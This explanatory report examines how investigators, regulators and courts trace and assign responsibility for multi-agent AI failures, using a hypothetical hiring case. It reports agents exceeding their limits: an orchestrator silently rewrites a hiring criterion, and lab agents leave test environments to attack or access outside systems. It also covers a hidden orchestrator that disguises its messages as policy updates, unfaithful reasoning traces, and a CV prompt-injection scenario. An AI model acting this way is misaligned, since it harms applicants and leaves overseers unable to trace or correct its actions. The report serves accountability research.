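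The tools can be more useful to vendors that have received many complaints. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often in the hand-built system, despite poor accuracy on single cases.

### Attribution from incomplete records

Whether an investigator can find the step that caused a failure depends heavily on what the vendor recorded. Chen and colleagues tested an attribution agent that could search the records of 220 failures. It found the right step in 30% of cases when it had the full records, and in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. They estimate that people can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset from outputs alone.

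In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial failures that resemble the recruitment case. Early in each run, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. The later components handle that reference correctly, and a final check finds that the system has changed the wrong record. Given full records of each run, five language models located the origin of the failure in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When Zhu and Pu kept only the general fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions cover, the models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. When they removed only the content of the decision, the models never found the origin. A vendor that doesn't record the text of its orchestrator's instructions would have much the same difficulty tracing a failure.

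Zhu and Pu also made pairs of failures with identical visible records but different origins, so the only correct answer was that the records don't establish the cause. Two of the five models named a single cause every time, even when the prompt told them to check whether the evidence was sufficient. The surviving records for Applicant 217 can't clearly show whether the cause was a stored preference or the model's own reading, so an investigator should expect some models to pick one anyway.

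### Specification, coordination and checking

MAST, a 2025 classification of multi-agent failures, has 14 categories covering faults in system design and specification, coordination between agents, and checking of results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which reviews MAST's findings on more than 1,600 traces, reports that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. Investigators therefore have reason not to begin every inquiry by looking for a bad model.

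The categories can't identify the cause of a particular failure, though. Applicant 217's rejection fits all three groups. The standing instructions didn't require the orchestrator to pass criteria on word for word, the orchestrator changed the request when it delegated the task, and nobody compared the two versions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. They point out that failures of checking often appeared in the successful runs studied for MAST too. They argue that before claiming something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, an investigator should change only that thing and run the agent again.

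### Rerunning the decision

In the recruitment case, the vendor can restore the scoring subagent to its March state and give it application 217 many times, changing only the criterion. A hypothetical result might look like this.

| Criterion | Runs | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| "Five years' experience" | 200 | 6 (3%) |
| "Five years' experience without a break" | 200 | 194 (97%) |

If these rates are accurate, at most 3 of every 97 rejections under the altered criterion would have happened anyway. The added words therefore very probably caused Applicant 217's rejection.

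The vendor can use the same method to investigate where the words "without a break" came from. It runs the orchestrator 200 times with about 90 tokens of unrelated preferences in its memory, the amount that the model company's usage data suggests, and 200 times with a preference for unbroken careers. The unrelated text is a placebo that keeps the memory the same length in both sets of runs, so only its content differs. Suppose the orchestrator adds the words in 2 of the first 200 runs (1%) and 180 of the second (90%). It is then 90 times as likely to add them when its memory holds such a preference.

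That isn't the same as a 90-to-1 chance that it did, because few customers may store preferences of this kind. If 1 in 20 does, the odds before looking at the words are 1 to 19, and afterwards they are

90 × 1/19 ≈ 4.7 to 1, or about 83%.

The 83% figure is uncertain because two additions in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%, which would reduce the figure to 57%. The vendor would need many more runs, and a good reason for the "1 in 20", before anyone should rely on the answer.

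Randomness in the surrounding software, as well as in the model, can make a rerun differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in the other. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original. Agreement among reruns therefore doesn't prove that they reproduce the original run. The final outcome was the same throughout, so comparing outcomes wouldn't have revealed the differences.

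Companies that rent a model may be unable to repeat a run exactly, so the vendor here compares rates over many runs. The model company may also have withdrawn the March version by October, and a rerun on its successor is mainly evidence of how the newer version behaves.

The data may have changed too. Seven months have passed since March, so a subagent that counts applicant 217's experience up to today's date could pass an application it once rejected. The database also now lists the application as "rejected", and a subagent that can see that entry may simply repeat it. The vendor should restore the old data and set the system's clock to 1 March. It should then rerun some other decisions from that day without changing anything, and report how often the results match the originals.

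If the vendor and the employer have deleted the other applications, reruns can't show whether Applicant 217 would have reached the shortlist. Reruns also seem to help automated attribution only a little. When Chen and colleagues let their attribution agent rerun the systems it was investigating, it identified the correct step 33.3% of the time, up from 30.3%.

### What a reasoning trace can prove

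The vendor deleted the orchestrator's plan. If the plan had survived and contained the sentence "Five years' experience normally means continuous experience," an investigator might have concluded too soon that the model had misread the request.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. The researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and their rates may not apply to the vendor's. But the result is a good reason not to assume that something had no influence because the reasoning doesn't mention it. Even if the orchestrator's reasoning had never mentioned a stored preference, the preference could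 still have produced the condition.

A model's response can also depend on where a message appears to come from, which a reader of the text could easily overlook. A 2026 experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite presented models with the same wrong claim, word for word, either as their own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on its apparent source. Whether the scoring subagent would have queried its instruction may similarly have depended on who appeared to have sent it.

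Investigators can test a reasoning trace the same way they test a criterion. They remove the sentence about continuous experience, let the orchestrator continue from that point many times, and count how often it still adds the condition. If the rate barely changes, the sentence probably didn't cause the orchestrator to add the condition.

A trace is more useful as evidence of what information an agent had. If both the application and the scoring subagent's reasoning mentioned parental leave, the investigator would know that the subagent had received the reason for the gap. That helps establish who had this information, even if the leave played no part in the rejection.

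### When the log names the wrong source

Reasoning text is also central to Fukui's experiment on hidden orchestrators. Fukui ran 365 simulations, each with five agents that could write publicly, privately or to one another. The groups had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. Some also received long ethical instructions. In 180 runs, the agents faced an automated facility that made increasingly abusive demands and finally told them to choose someone to send into the freezing cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of those runs.

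The private text differed sharply between roles. These are the averages for the facility scenario in groups with the long ethical instructions.

| Role | Private share of actions | Words written publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Workers under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Workers under a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Agents with no leader | 6.1% | 1,336 |

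In the review task, every group found at least one planted error, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration distorts agents' internal states in a way that testing their output can't detect.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Fukui's main measure, the "dissociation index", adds the share of private actions to a count of protective words and subtracts a count of sexual ones. Despite its psychiatric name, the index describes what the agents wrote and doesn't measure an inner state. The hidden orchestrator was also told that the other agents couldn't directly see its statements, so writing more privately may just have been a sensible way to play the role.

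The keywords that Fukui used to score error detection in the reviews also appeared in all 60 runs with a clean specification, so a match doesn't prove that an agent found an error. The keywords were much more frequent when errors were present, so the agents probably did find the errors, but every group scored 100%, so the score can't reveal a difference between groups. The private text and the error detection also came from different tasks, so the experiment can't establish that the same agents produced disturbed private text and detected every error.

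All the main results come from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a scenario unlike an office. Fukui registered the hypotheses and analysis plan on 15 March 2026, one day after collecting the data from the facility scenario but before analysing any of it. The registered plan did not include the comparison between orchestrators and their workers.

When the hidden orchestrator edited the discussion, the workers received its text under the heading "Team policy has been updated". An auditor reading a worker's log would therefore see a change of policy but no sign that another agent had written it. A keyword search found no worker that had identified the orchestrator.

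If the recruitment system labelled its messages this way, someone who read only the scoring subagent's log would look for a policy on career breaks and the manager who approved it, though there may be no such policy or manager. The harness should record the real sender of every message next to the label the receiving agent sees.

### Checks that no agent made

Methods that look for a decisive step assume that some agent took a wrong step, but sometimes each agent does its own part properly and the harm happens because nobody made a necessary check. One cause of such missed checks is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone.

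Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in AI agents. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

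The teams usually built less safe software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A vendor therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how the same model behaves alone, or from the team's results on another task.

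Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The next table gives the improvement over an ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of it remained after allowing for those three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Improvement in sepsis cases caught | Remaining after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
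|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The project manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

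The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements but only observed whether agents ran tests, noticed problems and fixed them. The model that marked the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgement, although it had to support every mark with a quotation. In the news task, these behaviours consistently accounted for the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models.

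Still, the pattern closely fits the recruitment system. The orchestrator delegated scoring to a subagent, and no agent had the job of checking whether the criterion was still the recruiter's. No log recorded that this check was missing. The vendor could assign the check to one agent and give it the full request, every instruction and the power to stop the run. If "without a break" then got through, an investigator could find the failed check in the trace and date it.

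## Reporting an incident and answering the authorities

The vendor may have to report the rejection of Applicant 217 before anyone knows where the words "without a break" came from. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the EU country where the incident happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to

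- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm from a hiring system would usually fall under fundamental rights, because that heading covers discrimination.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73*, as amended and published online by the European Commission, also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

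| Incident | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" across several EU countries | Day 2 |
| Death | Day 10 |
| Any other serious incident | Day 15 |

A company that can't establish the facts in time may send an incomplete initial report and complete it later.

### When the duty begins

The start date of the reporting duty is not entirely clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The postponement described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply on 2 December 2027, a vendor arguably has no high-risk recruitment system to report on. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation,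 lists the duty as applicable since August 2026 to AI in regulated products. The same difficulty arises there, because the classification rules for those products start even later.

The employer's duty to pass on news of an incident is in one of the postponed sections, so it clearly starts in December 2027. Applicant 217 was rejected in March 2028 and complained that October, both after the duty starts. The vendor could still fall outside the Act if its system was on the market before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly since, but we assume from here on that the Act applies.

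### Indirect causes and the meaning of "aware"

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out late that September, with a template for the reports. The Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only the drafts in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

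Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. The cause can be indirect. In one of the European Commission's examples, which is close to the recruitment case, a system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer pursues only the applications that passed. The recruiter's approval therefore wouldn't break the causal link between the system and the harm. The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users, so the vendor might blame the recruiter's quick approval, but that argument is weak because the rejected names weren't on the shortlist.

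The Commission's draft is narrower on fundamental rights. It would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", although the Act doesn't use the word "serious" for breaches of this kind. The draft doesn't set a number for "large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender, which is a practice rather than a single rejection.

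The draft doesn't define "aware", although every deadline depends on it. The European Commission's template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for the date someone detected the incident and the date the manufacturer became aware that it was reportable. A provider could argue that the deadline runs only from the second date. Authorities have good reason to reject that argument, because it would let a provider delay its deadline by delaying its legal analysis.

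### What the employer must do

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The provider, not the deployer, must investigate the cause and write the full report.

If the employer can't reach the vendor, however, the vendor's duties under Article 73 pass to the employer. The European Commission would treat the vendor as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours, so the employer could take on these duties after only a day, for software it can't inspect. The vendor can prevent the transfer by replying, even if it only writes "our engineers are looking into this" and sends no logs. It then remains responsible for the report, but the employer still doesn't have the orchestrator's instruction. The employer should therefore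 take the separate notice to the authority seriously, because the authority can demand logs that the employer can't.

### Applicant 217 on day 15

Suppose the complaint arrives on 2 October 2028. The employer still has the applications, and on 5 October it finds that the system rejected every applicant whose five years' experience included a break. This group included 39 of the 200 women who applied and 9 of the 200 men.

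39 ÷ 200 = 19.5% of women  
9 ÷ 200 = 4.5% of men

EU equality law forbids a neutral-looking rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. A break in employment excluded women more than four times as often as men, so it is reasonable to suspect a breach, though nobody has yet established one.

Whether the incident is reportable depends on its scale. One applicant's rejection probably wouldn't meet the draft's test, and 48 rejections at one employer are a borderline case. If the vendor's orchestrator had made the same change for 30 similar employers, about 1,440 people would have lost their chance, and the case for reporting would be strong. Only the vendor can check whether this happened. If it found the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three EU countries at once, the incident might count as a widespread infringement, which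 the vendor would have to report within two days instead of 15. It may not qualify, because the breach must also harm people's "collective interests", and the Commission's examples of those are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions.

The vendor should send an initial report even if it is unsure whether the incident is reportable. The template lets it close the case later by concluding in a final report that the incident was not reportable.

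The employer tells the vendor on 6 October. The deadline is 21 October if the 15 days run from when the vendor itself became aware, 20 October if they run from when the employer discovered the pattern, and 17 October if they run from the complaint. A cautious vendor would report by 17 October.

If the vendor never answers, the employer has to report without the vendor's logs, but it can still fill in much of the template.

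| Part of the template | What the employer can write | What it must leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The recruiter asked for five years' experience, and the system rejected all 48 applicants who had it with a break | The exact condition the system applied |
| Effects | It rejected 39 women and 9 men in this group | The effect on other employers' applicants |
| Likely causality | The employer's database shows that the scoring subagent made the rejections and that an orchestrator called it | Whether the condition came from the model, its memory or its standing instructions |
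| Action taken | The employer has paused screening, and a person is reviewing the 48 applications | Any repair to the orchestrator |
| Further investigation | The employer has asked for the instructions, memory and software versions | The root cause, which belongs in the final report |

The employer shouldn't write that the model misread the request or that the vendor discriminates against parents, because it doesn't know that either is true. It can file the form without admitting fault, since the European Commission's template states that a report isn't a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident.

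The template suits a physical product better than a group of agents. It has boxes for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, but none for the agent involved or the instruction it received. It also has a box for the number of users affected. On a literal reading, the recruiter is the only user here, so the employer should include the 48 applicants in the description.

### Repairing the system before telling the authorities

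Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This order matters because the vendor's engineers will want to correct the orchestrator at once.

The European Commission's draft interprets this broadly, to include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, changes to log files, and anything that makes data unavailable, such as switching off a monitoring tool. Adding the line "pass on criteria word for word" to the standing instructions would be a configuration change to the component that altered the criterion. The vendor can still add it the same day, because the Act requires only notice, not permission. Reruns on a separate copy shouldn't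 cause a problem, because they leave the original unchanged.

The draft doesn't cover logs that a retention schedule deletes automatically during the investigation, so the vendor should put a legal hold on them. The prohibition in Article 73(6) applies only to the provider, so an employer that clears its saved preferences in the vendor's product could destroy useful evidence without breaching it, unless the employer has taken over the vendor's duties.

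### What the authorities can demand

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These can include a product recall, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, so a report may have commercial consequences well before the vendor finishes its investigation. In a case about fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies.

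Article 21 requires the provider to respond to an authority's reasoned request by handing over the documents that demonstrate compliance and the automatically generated logs under the provider's control. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used to develop the system, where the authority needs them. The authority should expressly ask for every instruction that passed between agents, because a request for the ranking scores alone wouldn't cover them. Under the Act, authorities can fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover for answering with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

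An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. The code would be of limited use in Applicant 217's case. It might show that the system had no step comparing the orchestrator's instruction with the recruiter's request, but it wouldn't contain the instruction.

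The orchestrator's standing instructions are harder to classify, and the Act doesn't resolve the question. They are written in ordinary English, but they control the software much as code does, so a vendor could insist that the stricter conditions for source code apply. They are probably better classified as part of the documentation, since they describe what the provider designed the system to do.

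If the model company has the missing information, the authority can ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, and a model company that deletes text after 30 days may have nothing left by then. The AI Office has a larger role when one company makes both the system and the underlying model. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the summer's amendments expanded the office's enforcement role, and it receives the incident reports on such systems. The hiring vendor rents its model from another company, so it reports incidents to the national authority.

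Article 78 requires authorities to request only the data that is strictly necessary, to delete it when they no longer need it, and to protect trade secrets, including source code. An applicant who complains therefore shouldn't expect to receive the authority's file. Getting evidence for a civil claim is a separate process.

### Reports to other authorities

The rejection of Applicant 217 isn't a personal data breach under the GDPR, because no data was lost or disclosed. It would be a breach if an applicant hid text in a CV that made the scoring subagent email all 400 applications to a stranger. The employer would then have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

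A company that is also an essential or important entity under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Banks and other financial firms report major technology incidents under DORA, the EU regulation on their digital resilience. The Commission's template for the AI Act has a field for reports already made under other laws, and all the reports should give the same dates and description of the event.

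Article 73(9) removes some of the duplication. If the provider of a system listed in Annex III already has equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A failure of a bank's credit-scoring system would therefore fall under DORA. In an example from the European Commission's draft, a system that systematically refuses loans to people from certain postcodes would still require a report under the AI Act. The Commission has promised to explain the other overlaps later.

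### Duties on the developers of the most capable models

Companies that develop the most capable models have separate duties, which do not bind an ordinary company that uses agents or a hiring vendor that only rents a model. In the recruitment case, these duties could apply only to the model's developer.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, gives more detailed guidance. The Commission issued a template for the reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what the reports must contain, including a root-cause analysis. Under the code, reports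 should also describe the chain of events that led to the harm and the model's part in it.

New York, California and Illinois have passed their own laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares them, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Rule | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Report the chain of events and the root cause | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
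| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |

The state laws cover catastrophic risks, so a biased hiring filter would fall far below their thresholds. The hiring vendor could still borrow from the EU code and report the chain of events. An authority needs that information when one agent has instructed another, and the template for high-risk systems has no separate field for it.

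These developers also have to judge for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the company had filed no formal report about a separate episode in May 2026, in which, according to independent researchers, its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

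### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It first used these powers that month, when it requested information from leading developers it did not name, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported.

The AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern agents that left their test environments, in the attack on Hugging Face and in a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed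 the inquiries in October.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was under formal investigation in early December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. If proceedings open, the Commission could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules in force since 10 August, which cover the Commission's technical access to models, the companies' right to see the file and the protection of confidential information.

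The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Lawyers told the press in October that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

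Article 2(6) is a poor fit for a model that a company tests in the hope of selling it. Article 2(8) is more useful to the companies, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It doesn't exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the companies can reply that they never intended to test their agents on anyone else's systems. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU. If they were, it is hard to see how Article 2(8) could apply. If they weren't, the Commission would have to show that a duty attached to the companies' released models also covered what they did with unreleased ones. OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office is slightly at odds with the argument that the Act didn't apply, though a company can report an incident as a precaution.

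## Using the record to decide who is liable

An investigator may be able to prove that the orchestrator changed the criterion, but Applicant 217 can't sue the orchestrator. Under current law an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, owe anyone a duty or appear in court. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU never adopted the idea. Utah and Idaho have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI. A company or a human being has to answer for what the agent did, and the record helps a court decide which.

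### Defendants who blame the software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in February 2024 for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but another page of the site ruled out refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had written. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the argument, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 for negligent misrepresentation, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so the tribunal could read the chatbot's exact words.

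The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a single chatbot on the defendant's own website. It leaves open who is liable when the statement comes from another company's agent.

California has since barred part of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. A Californian vendor couldn't argue that its orchestrator had acted on its own, but it could argue that the recruiter's request was too vague.

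The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, similarly states in its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance".

### What a claimant has to prove

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty for Applicant 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss | Has no contract with the vendor, and usually none with the employer before a job offer |
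| Negligence | A duty of care, careless conduct, and harm that the carelessness caused | A lost chance of a job is purely financial harm, which many legal systems rarely compensate |
| Product liability | A defect, a harm that the law covers, and a causal link | EU law doesn't cover this harm |
| Discrimination | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then disprove | Needs figures about the other applicants |
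| Agency | That one party acted for another, within its real or apparent authority | Must show that the vendor acted for the employer |

In a negligence claim, the reruns of the scoring subagent would help prove causation, but they wouldn't show that anyone was careless. For evidence of that, Applicant 217 would want the vendor's support messages. If other customers had complained about career gaps and the engineers still hadn't added a check, a court could well find the vendor at fault.

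Agency mainly makes one party liable for another's acts, so a claimant normally combines it with one of the other routes. In law, an agent is a person or a company, so the scoring subagent is not one, even if its token names the recruiter it acts for. The vendor, as a company, can be the employer's agent, and the token can show how much authority the employer gave the vendor.

A business can also bind itself to a contract through software. Suppose an employer's purchasing agent orders 500 laptops when the manager asked for 50. A court would probably ask whether the seller could reasonably take the order as genuine. What the seller saw would therefore matter more than anything the orchestrator wrote to its subagents.

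### Why Applicant 217 would sue for discrimination

The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work covers access to jobs, including selection criteria. It bans indirect discrimination, meaning neutral-looking rules that disadvantage one sex, even if nobody intended the result. A claimant therefore doesn't have to find a prejudiced person, which helps when a model may have produced the rule.

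The directive also divides the burden of proof. Applicant 217 first has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer's own figures would probably be enough, since the rule excluded 19.5% of the women who applied and 4.5% of the men. The employer would then have to prove that it didn't discriminate, in practice by showing that the rule served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

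This employer would struggle to defend the condition as necessary, because its recruiter asked only for "five years' experience" and the employer never chose the condition. The orchestrator's instruction makes the condition harder to justify, so it would be a poor excuse. It is much more useful later, when the employer tries to recover its costs from the vendor.

If Applicant 217 is one of the nine men the rule excluded, his claim is less certain, because the rule mainly disadvantaged women. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about ethnic origin, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a claim by someone outside the disadvantaged group who had suffered alongside it. A court might extend that reasoning to sex.

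Applicant 217 also has to obtain the figures, and EU law helps only moderately. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or why, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information may count towards a presumption of discrimination. Data protection law may provide more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a person subject to an automated decision can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the screening counts as such a decision, a truthful explanation would have to mention unbroken employment.

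Compensation may be small, because national law may cap it if the employer proves that the applicant's only loss was the refusal to consider the application. To prove that, the employer would need to show that Applicant 217 wouldn't have got the job anyway, so it would need to have kept the scores or applications of the people who ranked higher.

### Suing the vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*

National equality laws in Europe mostly target employers, so it's uncertain whether Applicant 217 could sue the vendor for discrimination. In the United States, however, Derek Mobley sued the recruitment software vendor Workday in 2023 after employers that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his claim as discrimination based on race, age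 and disability.

Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that the federal statutes cover employers' agents as well as employers, so an employer can't escape liability by handing its hiring to a third party, and the third party may be liable too. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* adds that the ruling depended heavily on how much the software allegedly decided by itself. One piece of evidence was a rejection email Mobley received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which suggested that no human had read the application.

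In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Her order of 22 June 2026 is closer still to the recruitment case. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff making this claim has asthma and has survived cancer, and that she linked her rejections to patterns of medical leave and treatment. The judge also let claims under California law proceed for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from California. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

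These orders only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove that Workday discriminated against people and that it was its customers' agent. The court has not decided either point. Workday calls the claims false, and maintains that its tools evaluate only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. Neither *Moffatt* nor these orders depended on one agent giving another an altered instruction, so neither case has yet established what difference that would make.

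### The Product Liability Directive and the deleted photographs

Europe's largest recent change to liability law gives Applicant 217 almost no help. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every care, and its definition of a product expressly includes software. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this applies whether the software is installed on a device or runs in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.

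Only human beings can claim, and only for

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for professional purposes, or
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

A missed interview is not among the harms the Directive covers. Its recitals list discrimination and purely financial loss among the harms that don't trigger liability by themselves, so the Directive also doesn't cover an agent wasting its user's money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

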